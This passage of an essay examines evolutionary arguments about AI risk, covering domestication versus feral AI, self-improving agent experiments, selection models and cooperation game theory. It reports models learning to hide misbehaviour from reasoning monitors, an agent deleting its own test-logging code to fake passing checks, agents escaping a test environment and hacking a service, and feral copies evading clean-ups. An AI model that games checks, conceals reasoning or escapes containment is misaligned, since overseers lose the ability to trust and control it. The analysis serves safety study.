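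Boehm's comparison with people also fails in one respect. Catching one thief reveals little about anyone else, but AI agents often share their weights or prompts, so catching one agent is evidence against every copy. The selective cheater pads a fifth of its bills, with a 2% chance of being caught each time, so clients will catch it about four times in every thousand jobs. A developer could then retrain the entire lineage.

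Retraining may teach a system to hide the habit rather than drop it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range. Weak penalties leave selfish behaviour worthwhile, while very strong ones can increase the incentive to fake compliance or evade inspection. In the billing example, tripling the penalty to 60 would make cheating unprofitable at any risk of detection above 5%, but it would also triple the value of escaping detection. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to conceal it.

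Hendrycks fears that selection could produce agents that pass even a perfect lie detector because they sincerely believe their dangerous plans are safe. *Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some support for this. Agents that repeatedly competed and revised their own strategies became more deceptive, even where honest strategies could still succeed. They also began to rationalise their dishonesty, and under sustained pressure some denied it. It is hard to tell whether the agents that denied it were deceiving themselves or lying.

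### Fitness convergence and global coordination

Hendrycks extends the argument with an idea he calls fitness convergence. A system that can edit its own code can edit its values. One that valued only its own propagation would outcompete others that devoted resources to beauty, pleasure or friendship, so the values of competitive systems would converge on fitness. This differs from the instrumental convergence behind power-seeking, because a fitness maximiser would give up some power to create capable offspring if that helped it spread more than hoarding power would.

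Biology gives this idea limited support. Bostrom points out that men could have the most children by donating as much sperm as possible to sperm banks, yet most don't want to. Evolution gave people desires for things that used to lead to children, such as sex, and only a weak desire for reproductive success itself. Bostrom adds that people might evolve a stronger one if technology and society stopped changing. AI systems that evolved much faster than people might develop it sooner.

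But a system can be very fit without valuing fitness. The agents that prospered in the simulated market had no knowledge of how it paid them. Hendrycks writes that valuing anything other than fitness would be self-destructive, which seems too strong. A system that values accurate bookkeeping will spread as long as customers want accurate books. Valuing fitness directly would help a system most when conditions change so quickly that its existing behavior stops working. It could also backfire, because a developer who discovered that a system valued only its own spread would have good reason to delete it.

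Hendrycks expects this outcome by default but doesn't regard it as inevitable. He concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and so stop natural selection, and he urges companies and countries to attempt it. He also recommends safety research, regulation and a coalition of AI systems to restrain selfish ones.

Less coordination than a singleton may be enough in some cases. In arguing for a singleton, Bostrom assumes that a country that restrains its agents becomes less productive and loses ground to the others, but he exempts measures that raise productivity. Unpredictable checks on padded bills could be one such measure, since they cost no more than predictable ones and make cheating unprofitable. A country could adopt them alone. The autonomous weapons are a harder case because the side that shows restraint loses the war.

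Both sides largely accept that selection acts on AI systems, so the dispute is about the other three premises. Whether competition overrides designers depends on whether harmful traits spread faster than developers and regulators can find and remove them. The premise that "weaker constraints win" is true only where agents can tell when nobody is checking and clients can't, or won't, favour agents that are unable to cheat. Testing the premise about cooperation requires evidence on whether reciprocity and the choice of partners protect people now, and whether they would still do so once AI systems could maintain and copy themselves without help.

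## Domestication and evolution without human control

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions cover breeding as well as natural selection, but they object that Hendrycks switches definitions. He uses the broad definition to show that selection acts on AI, then predicts the results from a narrower one that covers only blind selection. Blind selection favours self-preservation and hoarding resources almost everywhere, because an animal that stays alive and well fed usually leaves more offspring. A breeder can reverse this. People often kill a dog that bites, or at least stop it from breeding, so meekness raises a dog's fitness.

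Darwin used breeding to introduce natural selection in *On the Origin of Species*. "Man selects only for his own good", he wrote, whereas nature selects for the good of the creature itself. He wanted readers to conclude that nature could achieve even more than breeders had. Boudry and Friederich find some reassurance about AI in the same contrast. Darwin also described an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without planning to. Much of the AI market probably works this way. A company that renews one assistant and cancels another does so for the sake of this year's work, without thinking about the assistant's descendants.

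Biologists usually define domestication as human control over reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case because most choose their own mates. An animal population that escapes human control and breeds on its own is feral, and Boudry and Friederich would also call AI systems feral if they copied themselves without supervision. They add that a domesticated system need not be tame. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects its AI for lethality would still be domesticating it under this definition.

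### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He placed populations in an imaginary space with several dimensions, where textbook cases sit in one region and marginal ones, such as slime moulds or competing empires, lie further out. One dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which maps every possible design to its fitness. On a smooth landscape, small changes in design have small effects on fitness. Boudry and Friederich add two more dimensions, the route of inheritance and the role of foresight.

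| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | High, with rare errors | Exact for copied weights, loose for imitated designs |
| Source of variation | Many small, undirected changes | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them complete redesigns |
| Fitness landscape | Fairly smooth | Uneven: a reworded prompt may change little, but a single coding error can be fatal |
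| Cause of success | The organism's own traits | The system's traits, plus price, marketing and the maker's reach |
| Reproductive specialisation | Separate cells for reproduction | No fixed division: weights, prompts and recipes can all pass on traits |
| Route of inheritance | From one or two parents | From parents, older relatives and rivals |
| Foresight | None | Considerable, in both designing variants and choosing among them |

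AI isn't necessarily safer because its evolution differs from the textbook case. Companies borrow from each other, which mixes AI lineages, but bacteria also acquire genes from unrelated lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a similar possibility, in which a language model might work out which function it needs to survive, then find the code and incorporate it.

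The argument depends mostly on foresight, which can guide which variants arise and which survive. Boudry and Friederich consider its influence on survival more important. Even if variation is random, a breeder gets tame animals by consistently keeping the tame ones.

### The farm-fox experiment

In the best-known demonstration, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the work after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter regularly offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and graded its response when it reached maturity. Only 4–5% of males and about 20% of females bred. The staff didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in tameness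 would be inherited as far as possible.

The top grade, the "domesticated elite", went to foxes that sought people out, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% by the late 1990s. The institute bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became fiercer.

The tame foxes changed in appearance too. Trut reported a white patch on the head in 12.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes, and a curled tail in 9.4%, compared with 0.8%. Floppy ears, perhaps the most famous change, rose only from 0.17% to 0.23%. Many biologists took these changes to be traits that come with tameness in mammals generally.

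Lord, Larson and colleagues challenged that reading in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the Estonian foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show foxes there with white patches, some apparently at ease with people. Belyaev therefore didn't start with wild animals, and some of the supposed by-products of tameness were already present. Trut and two colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were very different from their own.

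The criticism weakens the claim about correlated traits much more than the claim about behaviour. Strict selection for friendliness produced friendlier foxes, and selection for aggression produced more aggressive ones. A developer who tests twenty versions of a model and releases one is selecting about as strictly as Trut's team did among males. But a fox could hardly have known that its response to a hand would decide whether it bred. An AI system might recognise a test, and Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that did so would try to subvert its own domestication. They reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness that the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain.

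The fox breeders also had no competitor who profited from fiercer foxes. Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power as examples of competitive industries. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Some critics expected competition among nuclear operators to erode safety, but the estimated frequency of reactor core damage fell over the decades. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well, but they reply that breeders never understood their materials either and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. This is a fair reply to the objection that selection is blind when developers don't understand what they are selecting, but it is less reassuring about safety.

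### The Darwin Gödel Machine and Tierra

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves coding agents without people choosing which ones reproduce. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, and the parent uses a language model to rewrite its own code, producing an offspring. The program then tests the offspring on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, or on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot.

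Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990, had no such tests. Ray had first heard of self-copying programs about a decade earlier, from a stranger with a board game in a Harvard cafeteria, as adaptivesoftware recounts in *The artificial life lesson*. He placed one 80-instruction program in a block of simulated memory, and all it did was copy itself. Random errors altered the copies, and a routine called the reaper deleted old and faulty programs when memory ran short. A program's success depended only on how many copies it left.

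Ray reported in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that parasites soon appeared in Tierra. They were only 45 instructions long because they had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Resistant hosts evolved in response, followed by hyperparasites that took over the parasites' processing time to copy themselves. Some programs then came to depend on similar neighbours to reproduce, until cheats of 27 instructions exploited them. Tierra produced a form of cooperation as well as parasitism, but neither benefited people, since no human preference affected which programs survived.

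Boudry uses this contrast against Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging closer to evolution in an open environment. He points out that people chose its benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduced in the wild. He is right that people controlled reproduction, but Zhang and colleagues also describe an attempt to stop agents from claiming to have run tests that they hadn't run. A program checked the log for markers left by the agents' tools. One agent earned a perfect score on this human-set criterion by removing the code that recorded the markers, and the false claims continued.

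Fixed tests also limit progress. The Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) reports that self-improving systems typically get better for a while and then plateau, partly because their progress depends on how well their designers measure improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the lab's solution, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluation evolves alongside the agent and becomes harder as the agent improves. People built the system and can still stop it, but if the evaluator changes too, they no longer fix every criterion in advance. A domesticated system could then drift from what they wanted without escaping.

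### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The most direct debate about domestication took place in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* there in April 2026, distinguishing human-controlled "breeder" settings from open "ecosystem" settings. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, selfish replication in such ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and the three authors accept that breeder-like control lowers the risk. The two sides disagree about how secure that control is.

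**Breeding for intelligence.** Müller and colleagues argue that animal breeders selected for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't affect the breeders' ability to control the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the gap that lets humans control it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that manipulation doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. Boudry replies that decades of making chess programs stronger haven't made them harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

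Control can weaken because people become worse at checking the work, even if skill needn't bring ambition, as the chess example shows. Among the corner-cutting software agents, for example, the habit dies out only if the developer corrects more than a sixth of the copies. Suppose the developer initially catches 40%, but each generation is better at making unfinished work look finished, and the share caught falls by a tenth each time. After nine generations it is below a sixth, and corner-cutting begins to spread. This can happen without any agent wanting anything, but it doesn't happen if the developer's tests improve as fast as the agents do.

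Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so Müller and colleagues think the situation resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that animal and plant breeding was always decentralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, which produced a great variety of breeds. He argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

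This holds for traits that selectors disagree about. Owners wanted different things from sheepdogs and lapdogs, but hardly any wanted to be bitten, and that shared preference affected almost every breed. If AI users want different skills but all tend to keep whatever looks good in the first week, superficially impressive systems will spread everywhere. Selection by many people isn't blind, but nobody is responsible for the overall result.

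In their rejoinder, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes it harder to detect rare but catastrophic failures. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse. Boudry concedes that testing outward behaviour is risky, but points out that breeders produced reliable dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

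Rare failures can do more harm in AI systems than in dog breeding. If 3,000 independent tests reveal no failure, they give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. A system that does a million jobs a day could still fail up to a thousand times a day. A breeder can accept similar odds because one bad-tempered dog bites one person and doesn't have a million identical copies.

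**Imperfect containment.** Müller and colleagues compare attempts to remove self-copying AI to the use of antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose one in 10,000 copies of a feral program can evade a clean-up that deletes 99% of the rest. Evasive copies then make up about 1% of the survivors. If all survivors multiply at the same rate between clean-ups, evasive copies make up about half the population after a second clean-up and 99% after a third.

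Boudry accepts this reasoning and expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have faced antivirus software for decades without either side winning for good, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have tame AI systems to help hunt the feral ones. His view is also helped by the fact that the arithmetic applies only if copies differ in their ability to evade and pass that ability on. If no copy can evade, three clean-ups in quick succession leave only one in a million. His computer-virus analogy is weaker, because people write most new viruses, whereas a feral AI system that could program might improve its own methods of escape.

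Descent from domesticated systems might also help. A reader of Boudry's essay remarks that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people shaped their ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors, so any feral system would start with the habits its developers trained into it. How long those habits lasted would depend on the number of generations and on whether the habits helped or hindered copying.

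The remaining disagreement is about how soon to act. Müller and colleagues think the unauthorised self-copying that has already occurred makes action urgent. In their original paper, they asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, whereas AI has no such history. In their rejoinder, Müller and colleagues say they meant that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible.

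Boudry responds that precaution can also cause harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic because of rare blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. But he grants that catastrophic risks may call for a stricter rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. His opponents' main recommendation, as reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, goes further and calls for centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Such control seems hard to reconcile with freely downloadable weights, and Boudry's examples of harm from precaution are a stronger argument against it than against the narrower ban.

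### When AI systems design their successors

Breeders choose among offspring but don't design them. The same is true of people in Harris's model, where they allocate computing power to successors that AI systems propose. In symbols:

**y(t + 1) = QF y(t)**

Here y(t) lists how much of each program exists in generation t. F multiplies each amount by the program's fitness, which people control. Q then divides the result among each program's possible successors, according to how likely the program is to propose them. People don't control Q, because it depends on what the programs do when they run. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and no lineage returns to an earlier point on it. In the usual picture of DNA, by contrast, a later mutation can roughly undo an earlier one.

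In this model, a program's long-term success depends on what its descendants can design. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent:

**gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞**

Zₙ(s) is the amount of descendants that one unit of program n has after s generations, and gₙ is the lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After five, B's lineage is larger, at 5.1 units to 4.4. Since gₙ is 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, A's share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing. People who funded whichever program looked best today would at first give most of their money to A's lineage, even though B's grows faster in the long run.

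Harris first shows that average fitness need not rise. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and people can't select a better alternative if no program produces one. Harris then shows that this decline is prevented if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has its parent's fitness and produces only copies like itself. Under these conditions, the population's average fitness converges on the highest value that any lineage can reach or approach, because locked copies preserve each improvement and the fittest of them outgrow everything worse. Without an upper limit, unfit programs may keep reappearing in large numbers.

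High fitness is good for people only if it comes with usefulness. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness and stays within limits, the population's expected usefulness settles at the level for maximum fitness. This guarantee fails if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm. Almost every program may then be near maximum fitness while the expected outcome is disastrous, which supports the worry about rare failures that tests of outward behavior miss.

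In Harris's model, deception could also evolve without a selfish system at the start, which counters Boudry and Friederich's suspicion that the argument is circular. The finding that selection can favour both capability and deception assumes that systems inherit the two independently, and it relies on locking and limited fitness. It also depends on deception helping on balance. Selection would remove deception if evaluators caught it often enough to make its contribution negative.

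Harris tentatively recommends that people allocate computing power by objective, automated tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. The agent that disabled its own checking system in the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how serious that can be. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, the mixing of code from different lineages, and any response by the systems to what people do. It therefore can't settle how AI would evolve in an open environment, but it shows that controlling reproduction isn't enough to guarantee good results.

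### Signs that AI is going feral

Boudry and Friederich think the essential evidence would be AI systems that reproduce without human supervision, vary, and compete for resources such as computing time and money. Deception would count only if it built up over generations. They also argue that self-copying systems might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but it would help people only if the systems' plans served human interests.

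Müller and colleagues would sound the alarm earlier. They treat unauthorised copying itself as a step towards ferality, and they regard open-weight models as a setting where control is already loose. Rana and Singh offer a more practical test, with five properties to look for in an AI system and its surroundings:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
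- Something alters what it passes on, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, earnings, engagement or survival favour some variants over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, a command line or rented servers.

The simulated arithmetic market had only the middle three. The researchers' program made all the copies and the agents could only submit answers, so the experiment was clearly a case of domestication. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges, and not to release any agent that can acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Lineage records would also help settle the dispute, since investigators could see whether a human had selected a new variant.

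Isolated escapes are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This was a failure of containment, and it fits Müller and colleagues' warning that capable agents can get past the barriers around them. A commenter on Boudry's essay took it as clear evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, but to found a feral population, the agents would have had to leave copies that kept running and produced further copies without anyone's permission. Evidence of evolution would be stronger still if each attempt to remove those copies left descendants that were harder to remove than their ancestors.

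## When cooperators outcompete defectors

Hendrycks's fourth premise is that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature won't extend from AI systems to people. To test this, we need to know when each mechanism works. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a simple condition for each of five mechanisms: kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection.

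All five conditions are based on a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up c units of fitness so that another individual gains b, and a defector does nothing. Suppose a coding agent that checks another agent's work loses 1 unit of fitness and the other agent gains 3. Two cooperators then gain 2 each, and two defectors gain 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Cooperators again die out if agents meet at random, but each mechanism can reverse this if b is large enough relative to c.

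| Mechanism | Condition | Symbols | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | r: relatedness, the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent | r above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w: the chance that the same two individuals meet again | w above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | q: the chance of knowing the other's reputation | q above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k: the average number of neighbours each individual has | k below 3 |
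| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n: the maximum size of a group; m: the number of groups | n less than twice m |

The conditions for networks and groups are approximations for large populations in which payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. The group condition also assumes that there are many groups and they rarely split.

### Kin selection among copies

Kin selection favours help between relatives, because a relative may carry the same gene for helping. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as r > c/b, where r is relatedness, c is the helper's loss in fitness and b is the recipient's gain. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule when he remarked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Relatedness is 1/2 between brothers and 1/8 between cousins, so if the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, selection favours helping a brother but not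 a cousin.

Nowak also derives the rule from how often individuals interact with their own type. If everyone has a fraction r of their interactions with their own type and the rest with random members of the population, cooperators receive more help than defectors. The extra help is worth br, and cooperators lose c by giving help, so they do better than defectors whenever br exceeds c.

Copies of one model resemble relatives with a relatedness (r) of 1, so selection favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to write code and another to review it. If the reviewer passes faulty work, it loses 1 in future business and the writer gains 3, so their shared lineage gains 2 overall and the company gets bad code. This can happen even if neither copy cares about the other. But the reviewer must recognise copies of itself,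 or it would help rivals too. A rival that learned to imitate the model's style could also get this help without returning it.

How closely two agents are related depends on where a trait such as leniency is stored. If it comes from the weights, all copies share it. If it comes from a system prompt, two agents with identical weights but different prompts may be unrelated in this respect, while two different models with the same prompt may be closely related. Cancer is a biological precedent for harmful cooperation among near-copies. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies Nowak's five mechanisms to tumours, whose cells may help one another at the body's expense.

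People share no weights or prompts with AI systems, so their relatedness, r, is zero and kin selection can never favour AI systems that help people. Hendrycks points out that people are more closely related to cows than to AI. He is right that kinship won't protect people, but he also expects it to make AI systems in general favour one another. That doesn't follow, because a model that favoured its own copies would discriminate against a competitor's model as well as against people.

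Developers can also discourage favouritism by withdrawing the whole lineage when they discover a lenient reviewer. If withdrawal reduces the lineage's payoff by 100, passing faulty work is a losing strategy when the risk of discovery exceeds 2%.

### Direct reciprocity

Unrelated individuals can still gain by helping each other if they are likely to meet again. The simplest strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. If the probability of another round is always w, a relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat agents earn an average of 2/(1 − w) each. An agent that always defects gets 3 from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat can therefore resist defectors if 2/(1 − w) is more than 3, that is, if w exceeds 1/3.

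This condition explains how cooperation lasts, but not how it begins. A lone tit-for-tat agent among defectors loses 1 to every partner it meets. If w is 0.9, tit-for-tat starts to spread once about 6% of the population uses it, because the large gains from meeting one another outweigh the small losses to defectors. If w is 0.5, half the population must use it before it starts to spread.

Two AI agents that arrange deliveries between the same shop and warehouse every day easily satisfy these conditions, unlike two agents that meet once in an open marketplace. Agents also need a record of past dealings, which is useful only if the partner still behaves the same way. If an operator replaces the model behind an agent, that agent's record may become useless.

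The value of w can be high between an assistant and a paying customer. A subscriber with a 90% chance of renewing each month gives the assistant's lineage a w of 0.9. Good service benefits the lineage if wb > c, where b is what the customer's payment contributes to the lineage and c is what the service costs the lineage. The customer has to notice bad service and stop paying for it, but doesn't have to match the assistant's abilities.

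### Axelrod's tournaments and their successors

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Both used the payoffs from the earlier market-data example, where two cooperators earn 3 points each per round. For the first tournament, 14 scientists submitted programs, which played 200-round matches against each other, copies of themselves and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504 points per match, compared with the 600 it would have earned if both players had always cooperated.

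*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the earlier results before designing their programs. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice" (never defecting first), retaliating promptly, forgiving a partner that resumed cooperating, and being easy to understand.

Later work supports niceness more strongly than it supports tit-for-tat. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate related program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) used the first tournament's scores to work out which programs would have won if it had consisted of three groups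 followed by a final. Across all possible draws, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the time, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, so it wins tournaments by doing fairly well with almost everyone.

Knight and colleagues also entered the original programs in a field of 272 strategies. Computers had trained most of the leading ones, and the best of the originals, Borufsen's program, came 16th. The leaders cooperated closely with one another but apparently exploited weaker opponents. This is uncomfortably similar to what Hendrycks predicts for AI systems and people. An opponent is weak in this game if it responds badly to exploitation, however intelligent it is. For example, a customer who never reads the bills, and so doesn't cancel after a false one, is weak in this sense.

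**Mistakes and forgiveness.** Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating when a network fault makes one of them appear to defect. Its partner retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting until another error interrupts them. Each earns an average of 1 per round during this cycle instead of 2. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, average cooperation in the original field fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program, which can escape such cycles, finished ahead of tit-for-tat.

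Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Nowak gives the probability of forgiveness as 1 − c/b, which is two-thirds in the example. A constant defector then gets help in two-thirds of rounds and earns an average of 2 per round, the same as it would earn by cooperating. If the agent forgave more often, its partner would earn more by defecting than by cooperating.

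Another solution, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Nowak considers it better than tit-for-tat at maintaining cooperation once it is established. But a player who always defects can exploit it every other round. It also performed poorly when Wu and Axelrod tested it in 1995 against the second tournament's entries with 1% noise. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that generous tit-for-tat did well in the same test.

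**Extortion.** In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a simple strategy can force a partner to accept an unfair share, which researchers had for three decades mostly assumed was impossible. When cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3, one such strategy cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates receives an average of 1.8 points per round and gives up 1, so it earns 0.8, while the extortioner earns 2.4. Defecting would only reduce the partner's own earnings, so a partner that cares only about its own score keeps cooperating.

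However, extortion works badly against other extortioners. Two extortioners soon stop cooperating and earn nothing, while two generous agents earn close to 2 each. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) used the same cost and benefit and found that simulated populations of 100 evolved from extortion to generosity. Extortioners prospered only in very small populations, where an agent that beats its partner has beaten a large share of its competitors. This exception could matter for AI because, even with millions of agents running, there could be few competing strategies if the agents all descend from a handful of models.

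Extortion also fails against a partner that refuses to give in. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) describes a computer-trained strategy of this kind. An extortioner playing against it does best by offering an equal split. People can be unbending too, but perhaps less so with machines. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues had 256 students play against computer programs, with mutual cooperation worth 3 per round. When students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Extortion had no such advantage in games of 60 rounds or when students didn't know what they were playing against.

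The authors suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Customers who can't easily leave an AI service might therefore accept terms from it that they would reject from a person. The students couldn't switch to a rival program, and letting them choose partners could change the result considerably.

Widespread cooperation can undermine itself. When everyone cooperates, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same, so unconditional cooperation can become common by chance. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) shows that defectors can then invade. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) likewise describes cooperation as coming and going in cycles. Companies whose agents had dealt only with honest partners for years might stop paying for checks, which would make it easier for the next dishonest agent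 to exploit them.

García and Traulsen also warn that modellers usually choose a few strategies by hand, which can exaggerate how much cooperation evolves. They doubt that the inner workings of commercial agents will become fully transparent, so nobody can list all the ways such agents might cheat.

### Reputation

Indirect reciprocity lets strangers cooperate if they know enough about one another. In Nowak's model, a cooperator helps unless it knows that the other party is a defector. If q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, and help takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, a defector among cooperators earns 3(1 − q) on average. A cooperator earns 2, so cooperators do better when q exceeds 1/3.

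Reputation should be easier to record for AI agents than for people. A marketplace can log every transaction and show the log to every agent, which would help observers agree about who has behaved well. But an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Suppose the log identifies 90% of defectors, but a share s of these escape their records by changing names. The effective q is then 0.9 × (1 − s), and cooperation fails once s exceeds about 63%. A marketplace could treat all newcomers as suspects, but this would make it harder for honest ones to start.

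What counts as good behaviour also matters. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection in their model led to a simple norm. An individual gains a good reputation by helping those in good standing or refusing to help those in bad standing, and a bad one by doing the opposite. The norm supports cooperation among whoever is in good standing, but doesn't determine who that is. If AI agents following this norm gave people a bad standing, an agent that helped a person would lose the trust of other agents.

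Reputation is the only form of reciprocity that doesn't require the recipient to repay anything. People donate to charities that will never donate to them, and others think better of the donors for it. Similarly, an assistant that helps a customer with no money may win business from people who hear about it. Even AI systems could in principle reward each other for kindness to people, if they counted it toward an agent's reputation. But the mechanism doesn't make that norm more likely than one that ignores how agents treat people.

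### Networks and teams

Cooperators can also survive without memory or reputation if they live next to one another. Suppose agents are arranged in a ring, and a cooperator gives up 1 point for each of its two neighbours so that each neighbour gains 3. When an agent shuts down, its two neighbours compete to fill the space with a copy of themselves. If a defector shuts down at the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, the cooperator beside it has 3 − 2 = 1 point, because one of its neighbours cooperates, and the defector beside it has 0. If the cooperator at the border shuts down instead, the cooperator behind it has 6 − 2 = 4 points and the defector at the border has 3. The cooperator has the advantage in both cases, so the block of cooperators tends to grow.

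Nowak's condition implies that this advantage disappears when agents have three or more neighbours. An agent on the open internet may deal with thousands of others, and a successful prompt can replace agents anywhere, not just among its neighbours. Network reciprocity is therefore likely to be weak among AI systems outside small, closed supply chains. It applies even less directly to an assistant's dealings with people, since the assistant doesn't replace its user with a copy of itself. But dealing with a small, stable circle of people makes repeated meetings and known reputations more likely, which supports the other forms of reciprocity.

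Group selection may be more important, because companies already use AI agents in teams. In the model, defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed team, but teams of cooperators grow faster. When a team splits in two, another team disappears to make room. Cooperation can evolve if the benefit-to-cost ratio is greater than 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum team size and m is the number of teams. With a ratio of 3, cooperation can evolve in 40 teams of up to 20 agents, where the threshold is 1.5, but not in 40 teams of up to 200, where it is 6.

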